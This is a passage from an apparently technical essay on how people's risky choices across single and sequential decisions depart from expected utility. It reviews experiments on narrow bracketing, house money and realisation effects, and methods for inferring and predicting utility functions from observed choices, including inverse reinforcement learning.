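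The 28% isn't strong evidence on its own, because people answering at random would choose the dominated pair 25% of the time. Better evidence comes from another group of 45 people, who also played for real money but chose directly among the four combined results. None of them chose the dominated pair, and 38% chose the pair that dominates it, compared with 11% of those who made two separate decisions.

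Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical amounts. They added three pairs of decisions, all with 50–50 gambles. The table gives the share who chose the dominated pair. The separate results are averages over the versions of the survey.

| First decision | Second decision | Average loss | Decisions separate | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
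| Gain $240, or 25% chance of $1,000 | Lose $750, or 75% chance of losing $1,000 | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Nothing, or lose $500 / win $600 | Lose $500, or lose $1,000 / nothing | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| Gain $1,500, or gain $1,000 / $2,100 | Lose $500, or lose $1,000 / nothing | $50 | 50% | not tested |
| Gain $850, or gain $100 / $1,600 | Lose $650, or lose $1,550 / win $100 | $75 | 40% | 4% |

These shares are far above what random answers would produce. Rabin and Weizsäcker then fitted a statistical model in which everyone has the same utility function but some people bracket narrowly and others broadly. They estimated that 89% bracket narrowly. The fitted utility function was similar to the one in prospect theory, and a narrow bracketer with that function could lose $183 in a single pair of decisions.

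The assumption that everyone has the same utility function is a strong one, so Rabin and Weizsäcker also made a calculation without it. Two groups had faced the same combined options, presented differently. If everyone had bracketed broadly, the groups should have made similar choices, however much individuals differed in their attitudes to risk. At most a third of the choices were compatible with broad bracketing.

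Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, in which participants divided budgets in several decisions at once, rejected broad bracketing for 85% to 100% of participants across three experiments. Some of these participants may still have partially combined their decisions, so they were not necessarily all complete narrow bracketers.

Narrow bracketing doesn't explain every dominated choice either. In the second pair in the table, 29% chose the dominated option even when they saw the combined results, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

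People can also make dominated choices when there is only one decision. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) shows when people do this while dividing a budget between assets that pay in different circumstances. For example, suppose each euro buys either €3 if a fair coin lands heads or €2 if it lands tails. Someone who spends €30 of their €100 on heads and €70 on tails will receive €90 on heads or €140 on tails. They could have bought the same two amounts the other way round, €140 on heads and €90 on tails, for about €91.67 and kept the other €8.33.

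### Concurrent and sequential choices

Tversky and Kahneman's decisions are concurrent. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's version, participants read both decisions before they answered, and the researchers drew the lotteries only after both choices. So, unlike a player in a Markov decision process, nobody learned the result of one gamble before deciding on the other. The survey came closest to a sequence when it showed the two decisions on separate screens with other questions in between. In that format, the share of dominated answers fell from 53% to 44% for one pair and rose from 36% to 43% for another.

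The same argument applies if the decisions come one after the other, because the player can still take the risky gain and then the sure loss, whatever the first gamble pays. The popular pair is therefore still dominated, and no utility function of the total fits it. The percentages may change, however, because people who have just won or lost $1,000 might approach the second decision differently.

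The modified two-stage game shows how narrow bracketing can produce a dominated policy in a sequence. Suppose a player with square-root utility considers only the payments still to come, not what the coin toss has already paid. After a bad toss, the even chance of €100 or €220 has an expected utility of 12.42 and the sure €153 has a utility of 12.37, so the player gambles. After a good toss, the sure €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble 5.48, so the player takes the €50. These two choices make up the dominated policy described earlier. No utility function of the total payment can explain them, but a square root applied to each payment separately does.

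## Why people's sequential choices depart from a single utility

Narrow bracketers ignore the money they already hold, while other people take more or less risk depending on how they have done so far. A utility function of total money can explain much of this change in risk-taking. It can't explain different actions in the same state, at the same step and with the same total, unless both actions have the same expected utility.

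### Earlier gains and losses

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, ran experiments with real money and found that people took more risk after a gain. Thaler and Johnson called this the house money effect. After a loss, people were especially attracted to options that offered a chance to break even. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* adds that in most other cases a loss made people more cautious. It also summarises Thaler and Johnson's explanation of the house money effect, which is that people who are ahead treat a new loss as a reduction in their winnings until the winnings run out.

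Three of their problems illustrate the pattern:

- People who had just won $30 could stop or accept an even chance of winning or losing $9. Most gambled.
- People who had just lost $30 had the same choice. Most stopped.
- People who had just lost $30 could take $10 for sure or a one-in-three chance of $30. Most gambled.

A single utility function of the total can fit all three answers. Suppose utility rises by 1.2 per dollar up to a total of −$30, by 0.8 from there to −$20, by 1.2 from there to zero, by 1 from there to +$30, and by 1.1 after that. After the $30 gain, winning the $9 gamble adds 9.9 to utility and losing it subtracts 9. After the $30 loss, winning adds 7.2 and losing subtracts 10.8. In the third problem, the sure $10 adds 8, while the gamble adds 32/3, or about 10.7, on average. The function is odd, but it isn't contradictory, because the choices are made at different totals.

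Thaler and Johnson also presented the first problem without the earlier win, as a choice between $30 for sure and an even chance of $39 or $21. The possible totals are the same, but fewer than half of the participants now chose the gamble. Someone who cares only about the total would answer both versions the same way, unless they are indifferent between the options.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, found that racetrack bettors placed riskier bets after gains, mostly with the money they had won, and safer bets after losses. They also liked to break even, but this did not necessarily make them prefer riskier bets. Studies of futures traders have produced conflicting results on whether traders take more or less risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning.

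Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a gain. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates money won by gambling from windfalls, which participants were simply given, such as a fee for showing up. Windfalls consistently made people more willing to take risks, while gambling winnings had this effect much less often. A utility function of the total treats €10 from either source the same.

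The television game *Deal or No Deal* lets researchers study how earlier results affect people's choices when the prizes are very large. A contestant owns one of many closed briefcases, each containing a different amount of money. The contestant opens the other cases in stages, and after each stage a banker offers a sum to stop. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2008), Post, van den Assem, Baltussen and colleagues studied contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Contestants became less risk-averse after the game had gone much worse or much better than they expected.

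Contestants receive no money until the end of this game, so their running total stays at zero, and expected utility depends only on the current offer, the remaining amounts and the offers that may follow. Contestants with bad luck have smaller amounts left than those with good luck, so the shape of the utility function could explain some differences in their behaviour. Post and colleagues tried a flexible utility function and found that a version of prospect theory, with a reference point that depends on earlier stages, explained the choices better. The clearest contradiction would come from two games that start with different amounts but reach the same remaining amounts and offers. If a person accepted the offer in one and refused it in the other, a utility function of the prize could explain both choices only if the person were indifferent between accepting and refusing.

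### Realised and paper losses

In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) argued that the effect of a loss on risk-taking depends on whether the loss is realised. A loss is realised when money changes hands, as when an investor sells a share, and until then it is a paper loss. Imas found that people avoided risk after a realised loss but took more risk after a paper loss of the same size.

In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) repeated his main experiment with 203 people. Each person received an envelope containing €8 and could invest up to €2 in each of four rounds. In every round, the experimenter rolled a die in front of the room. Anyone whose lucky number came up received seven times their investment, and everyone else lost theirs. After the third round, half the participants settled up with the experimenter, handing back what they had lost or receiving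 what they had won. The others only saw their result on a screen and settled up after the fourth round.

The table shows the average investments in euros for people who lost all of the first three rounds and for people who won at least once.

| Result so far | Settled after round three? | Round three | Round four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | no | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| Three losses | yes | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
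| At least one win | no | 0.71 | 0.84 | +0.13 |
| At least one win | yes | 0.73 | 0.64 | −0.09 |

For the losers, settling up made a difference of 16 cents, compared with 38 cents in Imas's experiment. The 16-cent difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), although Merkle and colleagues had chosen a sample large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. For the winners, the difference was 22 cents and significant. The effect was strongly significant with everyone combined.

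These tests compare changes in investment between the last two rounds. The amounts invested in round four alone don't differ significantly between the two treatments, for either losers or winners. So there is good evidence that settling up matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

The explanation by Merkle and colleagues uses a mental account, a running record of gains and losses that a person closes when the money changes hands. Let T be the balance of the account, and let λ be greater than 1. The value of the balance is

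v(T) = T if T is zero or more, and λT if T is negative.

Losses below zero therefore weigh λ times as much as gains. Suppose λ = 2 and the player considers only the next round:

- With an open account at +€3, the player invests the full €2. Any loss only reduces the earlier gain, so it has a weight of 1.
- With an open account at −€3, the player invests 50 cents, because a win then pays exactly the €3 needed to break even. Beyond that, each extra euro invested adds 1 to the expected value through a possible win and subtracts 1.67 through a possible loss.
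- With a newly closed account, the player invests nothing, for the same reason.

As long as the account stays open, v is a utility function of the total with a kink at the starting point. The house money and break-even effects in this example are therefore compatible with expected utility. Closing the account moves the kink to the current total, and no fixed utility function can represent this shift. A fixed function could explain different investments at the same total only if both amounts were optimal.

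The model is too simple as it stands. A player with λ = 2 who looked only one round ahead would not have made the first bet, but participants invested between €0.71 and €0.98 on average in round one. As the model predicts, Merkle and colleagues report that people with paper gains almost never invested more than they had won. But this is a weak test, because even a winning 50-cent bet earns €3, which is more than the €2 limit.

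An ordinary utility function could also explain some of the caution after losses. With a square-root utility of wealth, a person should invest about 5.9% of their wealth in the final round. The losers who settled up had lost €2.43 on average, so they should invest about 14 cents less than if they had lost nothing, however much other money they have. But the same utility function predicts nearly the same reduction for people who had not settled up.

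In further experiments with 304 people, Merkle and colleagues found no significant effect of settling up, either for symmetric lotteries or for lotteries that usually pay a small gain but sometimes cause a large loss. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between realised and paper results for risks of the second kind. Her participants took more risk after gains and less after losses, a pattern that a utility function of the total can produce. Bets with a small chance of a large win are therefore the best place to look for the realisation effect.

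### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The average gain from a hundred bets is $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson proved that these answers contradict expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. The proof works backwards. Whatever wealth the colleague has before the last bet, he would rather not take it, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same argument, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. The condition has to hold from $9,900 below his starting wealth to $19,800 above it, the range of possible results before the last bet.

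Refusing the bet only at his current wealth is not enough. Suppose the colleague has the kinked utility function from the last section, with λ = 2.5. One bet has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets have an expected utility of

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25,

so he accepts a pair. This player would refuse a last bet only if his total were within about $33 of the starting point. Since every total in the series is a multiple of $100, he would refuse it only at exactly zero.

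Exponential utility satisfies Samuelson's condition. If its coefficient β is above about 0.0048 per dollar, a person with this utility refuses a single bet and any series of them. We can check whether a given person meets the condition by asking if they would take the single bet after various hypothetical gains and losses.

Gneezy and Potters tested a related idea in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997). In each of nine rounds, students could bet part of a fixed sum. Each bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other chose a bet for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The first group bet about half of their money on average, and the second about two-thirds. Haigh and List (2005) found a larger gap among professional traders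 than among students.

One explanation is that people judge each result when they see it. With the kinked utility function, a single bet is worth taking only if λ is below 1.25, while three bets together are worth taking if λ is below about 1.56. A student with λ = 1.4 who counts each set of results separately will therefore bet in the second group but not in the first.

A utility function of the final total doesn't depend on when the results appear, but that alone doesn't imply equal bets. The students in the first group could adjust each bet to their earnings so far, while those in the second had to commit for three rounds. Under linear or exponential utility, adjusting has no benefit, so the bets should be equal. Under other utility functions, the bets could differ somewhat. To rule out all of those functions, we would need the students' complete policies.

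### Plans that people do not keep

A person who maximises expected utility has no reason to change a plan once chance has settled some of the uncertainty. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested this in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. The common-ratio effect violates the independence condition and is closely related to the Allais choices. For example, many people prefer $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the same as the first, except that each chance of winning is divided by four.

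We can get from one pair to the other in small steps. Suppose a first lottery gives a person a 25% chance of reaching the choice between the $30 and the gamble, and nothing otherwise. The person may choose after winning this lottery or commit to a choice before it. The experimenter may also describe the same chances as a single lottery. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden gave different versions of such a problem to different groups. The choices of the group that chose after the first lottery differed significantly from those of the group that committed in advance.

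Each answer on its own fits some utility function. A person who commits to the gamble but takes the sure $30 after surviving fits only a function with U(30) = 0.8 × U(45), where U(0) = 0. Observing only one of the two answers would hide the problem. (The experimenters compared groups, so they did not observe individuals changing their minds.)

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa, Imas and Weber, 2025) compares people's plans for taking risks with their later choices, using experiments and records from a brokerage. People typically planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but once they had gained or lost, they tended to do the opposite.

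Suppose that a player can bet up to three times on a fair coin, winning or losing €10 each time. Compare a plan to stop at the first loss with a habit of stopping at the first win:

| Policy | Possible totals |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first loss | −€10 (1/2), €0 (1/4), €10 (1/8), €30 (1/8) |
| Stop at the first win | −€30 (1/8), −€10 (1/8), €0 (1/4), €10 (1/2) |

The plan limits the loss to €10 and keeps a chance of winning €30, whereas the habit limits the gain to €10 and keeps a chance of losing €30. Someone who starts playing because of the plan's distribution of outcomes may therefore end up with a risk they would never have accepted.

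One utility function can fit both the plan and the habit only if it gives them the same expected utility, since both must be optimal at the start. Linear utility does this because every bet is fair, which makes every policy in this game optimal. A tester would therefore find zero non-compatibility for both, even though the player changed their mind. A small charge for each bet would make the test more informative, because a player with linear utility would then refuse to play at all.

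### Small stakes and total wealth

So far, the total has meant the money from the problem. If it includes everything a person owns, even ordinary caution about small bets becomes hard to explain. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that if someone with a concave utility function would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever their wealth, they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large.

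A slightly weaker version of the result follows in a few steps:

1. If the person refuses the bet, the next $110 adds no more utility than the last $100 did. Per dollar, it is worth at most 10/11 as much.
2. Because U is concave, the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh for every $210 of additional wealth.
3. Count an extra dollar at the current wealth as 1. The next $210 is worth at most 210, the following $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an infinite prize is worth at most 2,310.
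4. Going down, the first $210 lost costs at least 210, the next at least 231, and so on. Losing $1,680, which is eight such steps, costs at least about 2,400.

The person therefore turns down an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is this cautious, so a concave utility function of total wealth can't explain refusing the small bet at every level of wealth.

One reply is that U should apply to income from the problem rather than total wealth. Some economists, including Cox and Sadiraj (2006), have argued that expected utility theory allows this. With a square-root utility of income, a person refuses the $110 bet only while their income from the problem is below $551.25. The theorem's condition then fails, and the person can be cautious about small bets without turning down very good large ones.

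Lazzati and Metelli's model also starts each problem at a total of zero, which can change the best policy in the two-stage game. The square-root player takes the safe €50 only when holding less than €40. If we counted savings, a player with at least €40 in the bank should gamble after either result. The best policy under square-root utility would then be risky–risky, the same as under linear utility.

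The reply also has a drawback, because if U applies to income, we have to say when one problem ends and the next begins. People who reset the total between problems can make dominated combinations of choices, as narrow bracketers do. And if settling up closes a mental account, people may reset the total partway through what the experimenter regards as a single problem.

### Mistaken beliefs and short plans

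All these explanations assume that people know the chances. Suppose a player with linear utility takes the coin toss in the two-stage game as a sign of luck, and thinks the gamble's chance of winning is 40% after a bad toss and 60% after a good one. With linear utility, the gamble is worth taking only if that chance is above about 41.7%, so the player chooses safe–risky. A player with square-root utility and correct beliefs makes the same choices. Someone who thinks that a win is due after a bad toss, and a loss after a good one, may choose risky–safe.

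Beliefs of this kind could produce the house money and break-even effects without any change in preferences. Such beliefs explain the realisation effect less well, because participants in Merkle and colleagues' experiment could check that the die was fair, and random assignment should make superstitions equally common in both treatments.

In general, behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning for inferring what people want from a series of choices. With four states and three actions, a policy that ignores the time step has eight independent numbers, but by their count, a model of the person's rewards, beliefs and discounting has 57. Many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting therefore fit the same behaviour equally well.

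Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true chances. Another approach is to study cases where the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on where professional tennis players choose to serve. Each player presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers can infer how players think each type of serve affects their chances of winning.

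For the gamble with a €120 prize, changing the safe amount is not enough to separate utility from belief. Suppose a player who has received nothing prefers the gamble to any safe amount below €30. The player may have square-root utility and believe that the chance of winning is 50%, or have linear utility and believe that it is 25%. Asking again after the player has received €100 separates the two cases, because the square-root player now wants at least €54 to give up the gamble, while the linear player still wants €30. But if the €100 also changes the player's belief, the new answer may not separate them. Asking for the belief directly would be better.

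People may also plan only a short way ahead, as many participants seemed to do in Houser and colleagues' and Korn and Bach's experiments. Suppose a player can take €20 now or wait one step for a 90% chance of €50. A player who considers only the current step takes the €20, but so does an extremely cautious player who has exponential utility with β above about 0.114 per euro, which is 20 times the level needed to refuse the gamble in the two-stage game. If the €50 is certain, no increasing utility function of the total fits the choice to take the €20, so a player who still takes it either fails to plan ahead or dislikes waiting.

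### Separating error from preference

People sometimes make different choices in exactly the same situation. The standard model for this is the rule that Xu and Ji used for players of a science game, written here with an amount of noise σ, so that a higher σ means more random choices. In the two-stage game,

chance of gambling = exp(Q(gamble)/σ) / [exp(Q(safe)/σ) + exp(Q(gamble)/σ)],

where Q is the expected utility of an action if the person chooses well afterwards. Computer scientists call this rule softmax, and economists call it the logit model.

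The noise makes errors rarer when they lose more utility. With the square-root utility function and σ = 1, the player wrongly gambles after €0 about 17% of the time and wrongly refuses the gamble after €100 about 46% of the time. The first error loses more than nine times as much utility as the second. If the player's hand instead slipped in 5% of rounds, both errors would be equally common.

The model can reject some utility functions. It implies that

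σ × ln(chance of gambling / chance of playing safe) = Q(gamble) − Q(safe).

Under linear utility, the right-hand side is €10 after either coin result, so the player should gamble equally often in both cases. If a person plays many times and gambles much more often after winning €100, linear utility can't explain the difference with any amount of this noise. Square-root utility with σ = 1 predicts gambling rates of about 17% and 54%, which we could check in the same way.

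If we allow any increasing utility function, we cannot separate noise from preference in this game, because one such function fits even a player who chooses at random. Adding a choice between a certain €150 and a certain €200 would help. Taking the €150 is always a mistake, so how often a person takes it shows how noisy their choices are.

Rawat and Rust explain that researchers disagree about what the noise in people's choices means. In the economic models, people choose the best action every time, but their preferences include passing influences that the researcher can't see, such as a player's urge to gamble that day. In some machine learning models, the same variation is error. Both interpretations can produce the same choice frequencies, but they imply different values for having a choice.

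A player with linear utility and σ = €10 who has received nothing gambles 73% of the time. The table shows the value of reaching this choice and how that value changes if we add a third option of €40 for sure.

| What the noise means | Value with two options | Value with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the player expects | €57.3 | €55.8 |
| Errors that the player doesn't expect | €60.0 | €60.0 |
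| Passing preferences | €63.1 | €64.1 |

If the noise in the player's choices is error, the extra option does harm because the player sometimes picks it by mistake. If the noise reflects real preferences that change from day to day, the extra option is useful on days when the player wants it. We can test which is true by offering the player €61.50 to skip the choice. A player who makes errors should usually accept, and one whose preferences change should usually refuse.

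The higher value under passing preferences appears to conflict with expected utility. Under the independence condition, a random choice is worth the average value of the actions it may lead to, which is €57.3 here, but this model adds €5.8. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events outside the person's control, and treats the extra €5.8 as the value of being able to choose. Its axioms concern how an artificial agent should choose, so they don't show that people value choice in this way.

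Pitis also points out that the softmax rule requires the relative chances of two actions not to depend on what other actions are available. This condition fails when some actions are nearly the same. Suppose the player in the table can choose between the safe €50 and two identical gambles, one with a red die and one with a blue die. The rule raises the total chance of gambling from 73% to 84%, although the player has no new reason to gamble. A tester who fits the rule to such a problem could mistake the effect of the number of gambles on offer for a taste for risk.

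The usual form of the model also assumes that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive. A player in a bold mood all evening will bet heavily in early rounds, have larger gains and losses, and continue to bet heavily. In the records, large results will then appear to lead to more risk-taking. Merkle and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because chance determined which participants settled up.

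Noise explains part of the common-ratio effect. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so mistakes become more common. With square-root utility and σ = 0.1, a person chooses the sure $30 over the 80% chance of $45 about 75% of the time, and chooses the 25% chance of $30 over the 20% chance of $45 about 57% of the time. Noise can't push the second figure below one half for any one person whose preferences satisfy expected utility.

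In a group, however, the majority in a single round of answers can reverse even if everyone has a stable utility function. Suppose three-quarters of the people choose the sure $30 90% of the time, and the rest like the gamble so much that they always take it. In the first pair, about 68% of the answers are for the $30. In the second pair, the people who usually chose the $30 choose the smaller prize only 63% of the time, so that prize gets about 48% of all answers. Asking each person the same questions many times would show whether anyone's own majority answer reverses.

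## Whether a utility that fits one problem predicts choices in another

A person's choices in a single problem reveal only part of their utility function, even if they have one stable function and never make a mistake. Predicting their choices in a new problem therefore requires either picking one of the functions that fit the observed choices or showing that all of those functions lead to the same prediction.

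### What a single choice reveals

Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which totals range from 0 to 2, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. A person chooses between two actions:

- Action A pays 1 immediately and then 0, 0.5 or 1, with chances of 40%, 50% and 10%.
- Action B pays 0.5 immediately and then 0.5 or 1, with chances of 20% and 80%.

If the person chooses A, their utility function must satisfy

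0.4 U(1) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.1 U(2) ≥ 0.2 U(1) + 0.8 U(1.5),

which simplifies to U(1.5) ≤ (2 + 2U(1))/3. In other words, U(1.5) lies at most a third of the way from U(1) to U(2).

Linear utility fails this condition because it puts U(1.5) exactly halfway. It gives A a utility of 1.35 and B a utility of 1.4, so its non-compatibility is 0.05. Every concave function also fails because it puts U(1.5) at least halfway. Many convex functions pass, including power functions with exponents above about 3.1, but the square function does not.

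The choice therefore rules out caution about totals between 1 and 2. It is consistent with a third of the possible pairs of values for U(1) and U(1.5), and it does not constrain the shape of U below 1. Researchers call such a utility function partially identifiable.

### Predicting choices when the problem changes

The remaining functions can disagree about a new problem. In Lazzati and Metelli's Proposition 4.1, a person first chooses between two gambles with the same average:

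- The spread gamble pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, each with a chance of one quarter.
- The middle gamble pays 0.25 or 0.75 with even chances.

The person takes the spread gamble. This choice fits any increasing utility function with U(0.25) + U(0.75) ≤ U(1). The chances then change, and the action that led to the middle gamble now leads to a long shot that has a 30% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. The table gives the expected utilities for two functions that fit the original choice.

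| Function | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Spread gamble | Middle gamble | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.015 | 0.597 |
| U₂ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.7475 | 0.5 | 0.597 |

Someone with U₁ switches to the long shot, while someone with U₂ stays with the spread gamble.

However, some predictions are the same under every function that fits the original choice. All of these functions value the spread gamble at between a quarter and a half of U(1), so the person will keep it if the long shot wins less than 25% of the time and switch if the long shot wins more than 50% of the time. Between these limits, the prediction depends on the function. Without the original choice, we could be sure of a switch only above 75%, so knowing that choice halves the uncertain range. For other problems, a linear program can find the smallest and largest difference in expected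 utility between two policies across all the functions that fit. If both differences have the same sign, every function that fits makes the same prediction.

Assumptions about the shape of U narrow the range further. All power functions with an exponent of at least 1 fit the original choice, but the 30% long shot has the higher expected utility only when the exponent is above about 5.6. If we assume a power function with a moderate exponent, we can therefore predict that the person will reject the long shot. U₁ is an extreme function, under which 0.75 is worth hardly more than nothing.

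Proposition 4.2 changes the rewards instead of the chances, and its two functions are much more alike. A person prefers an even chance of 0 or 1 to a 90% chance of 0.5 and a 10% chance of 1.5. This requires

U(1.5) ≤ 5U(1) − 9U(0.5).

(This inequality appears in the proof with the sign reversed, and neither example function satisfies the printed version.) Both functions have U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, but U(1) is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other.

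After the change, the person chooses between an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 and a 90% chance of 1. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 under both functions. The second has an expected utility of 0.81 if U(1) = 0.9 and 0.72 if U(1) = 0.8, so the better choice depends on the function. Choosing with the wrong function loses about 1% of the best expected utility if U(1) = 0.9 is correct, and 10% if U(1) = 0.8 is correct. A function that mispredicts the person's choice can therefore still be nearly harmless when used to choose on their behalf.

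### Imitating the person and valuing other policies

Proposition 4.3 gives the earlier example of a fitted utility function misleading an imitator even though the problem stays the same. A person takes 0.5 for sure instead of a 9% chance of 1. One function that fits this choice has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) ≈ 1.11, which makes the two options equally good. Another has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, which makes the gamble worth only 0.099. An imitator who relies on the first function has no reason to avoid the gamble, but if the second function is the true one, gambling lowers expected utility by 1.

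Fitting programs can easily produce functions of the first kind. Starting from linear utility, TRACTOR-UL reached a function for the always-safe player that makes all four policies equally good. An imitator using this function might break the tie by always gambling. If the player's true utility is ln(1 + x), this reduces the player's certainty equivalent from about €87 to €40. To avoid this, the imitator can choose a function that makes the player's own actions best by a clear margin. Lazzati and Metelli point out that copying the actions directly is simpler when the problem is unchanged.

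We can't always infer from a person's choice how much they would value a policy they didn't choose. Proposition 4.4 uses a choice between certain totals of 0, 1 and 2. The person takes 2, which fits every increasing utility function. Two such functions both have U(2) = 2, but one has U(1) = 0.1 and the other has U(1) = 1.1, so a policy that earns 1 has either 5% or 55% of the best possible utility.

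Both functions give this policy the same value in money, because a sure 1 has a certainty equivalent of 1 whatever U is. But they predict different choices when the person faces risk. With U(1) = 0.1, the person would give up a sure 1 for a gamble with more than a 5% chance of 2, while with U(1) = 1.1 they would need a chance above 55%.

### How many problems would be enough?

Observing a person's choices in several problems may help when one problem is not enough to identify their utility function. By Proposition 4.5, we can uniquely identify the function if we know all the person's optimal deterministic policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards. The result holds for any problem size with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

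The proof uses the standard gamble, with one complication. A model with fixed rewards pays the same first reward whichever way the gamble turns out, so no gamble can lead to both the lowest and the highest possible total. Lazzati and Metelli therefore find U(1) indirectly, with three comparisons. If the highest total is 2, these are:

- 1.5 for sure, or 2 with chance p and otherwise 1
- 1 for sure, or 1.5 with chance q and otherwise 0.5
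- 0.5 for sure, or 1 with chance r and otherwise 0

When p, q and r make the person indifferent in each case, the three equations give

U(1) = 2pq / [1 − q(1 − p) − (1 − q)r].

A person with linear utility answers 50% each time, which gives U(1) = 1. If all three answers are five percentage points too high, the formula gives about 1.2. With the same five-point error, a direct comparison between a sure 1 and a gamble on 2 or nothing would give 1.1, so the chain of questions roughly doubles the error in U(1).

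Once U(1) is known, each further amount requires one more comparison. Determining U exactly would take infinitely many comparisons, but we can approximate it with a limited number. If the person never makes a mistake, we can locate the indifference point in each comparison to within one percentage point by asking seven questions, each of which halves the remaining range. Twenty amounts would take 140 questions. Because U is increasing, its value at any amount between two neighbouring measured amounts must lie between its values at those two.

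A more serious doubt is that each problem contains only one real decision, and everything afterwards happens automatically. The proof therefore shows how to measure a person's utility for one-off gambles, and assumes that the same function governs their choices in longer problems. In the test with 15 people, utility functions measured with one-off gambles often fitted the five-step game poorly, so a study meant to predict sequential choices should include sequential problems.

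### Choosing informative problems

We can learn more from fewer questions if we skip those for which every remaining utility function predicts the same answer, as when one option dominates the other. This rules out any choice between gambles with the same two prizes, including the choices in Korn and Bach's survival game.

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed a method for choosing questions that reveal a person's risk aversion. In their model, a person has a cost for each outcome and judges a gamble by a weighted average of conditional value at risk (CVaR) at different levels, rather than by expected utility. The researcher starts with a finite list of candidates that includes the person's true preferences. The paper proves that for any two candidates, there is a problem in which the best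 action differs. This result requires some technical conditions, including at least three outcomes with different costs. The paper also proves a similar result for problems that go on forever, where the person also discounts later costs.

After each answer, the researcher calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one if that candidate is correct. This is non-compatibility applied to a different objective. Each candidate then receives a weight proportional to

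exp(−k × total regret so far).

A large k practically eliminates any candidate that an answer contradicts. A smaller k reduces its weight more gradually, which may protect against the person's mistakes, though Cheng and colleagues left that for later work. Even with randomly chosen problems, the weight of the true candidate approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

To learn the utility function faster, Cheng and colleagues look for a problem in which the best action under each of two likely candidates has high regret under the other. They multiply the two regrets and choose the problem with the largest product. The product is small when either regret is close to zero, so this avoids problems where the choice matters under one candidate but hardly matters under the other.

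To apply this rule to U₁ and U₂, suppose we can set the long shot's chance of winning. At 30%, the regrets are 0.092 and 0.1505, and their product is about 0.0138. The product is largest at about 31.5%, where both regrets are about 0.121. If k = 10 and the two functions start with equal weights, one answer to the question at 31.5% raises the weight of the function that agrees with the answer to about 77%.

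In simulations with three outcomes and two actions, questions designed this way identified the true candidate much faster than random questions did. The simulated people always answered optimally. Real people may make more mistakes on informative questions if those questions involve close choices.

Research on learning rewards also offers evidence on how to choose problems, although it assumes that the person cares only about the average. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the problem in which the best policy based on current knowledge is expected to fall furthest short of the best policy under the true rewards. In one example, an expert walks through a maze with three goals. If the maze is fixed, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so watching longer never reveals the other two. Their program, which moved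 obstacles between rounds, found all three goals in three rounds. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some had no solution.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained programs on a larger maze and three simulated robots, then tested them with different walls, body shapes or gravity. They gave each program 50 demonstrations. In the table, 0 is the performance of random actions and 100 is the expert's performance.

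| What the program learned from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, designed problems | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Rewards, random problems | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Rewards, one problem | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied actions, one problem | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Programs that learned rewards from several problems generally did better than those that learned from one. The advantage of designed problems over random ones is less certain. It is largest in the maze, at 18 points, but the random score there has a standard error of 12. For two of the robots, random problems did slightly better. Copying actions mostly failed when the problem changed, although it worked extremely well for the Swimmer.

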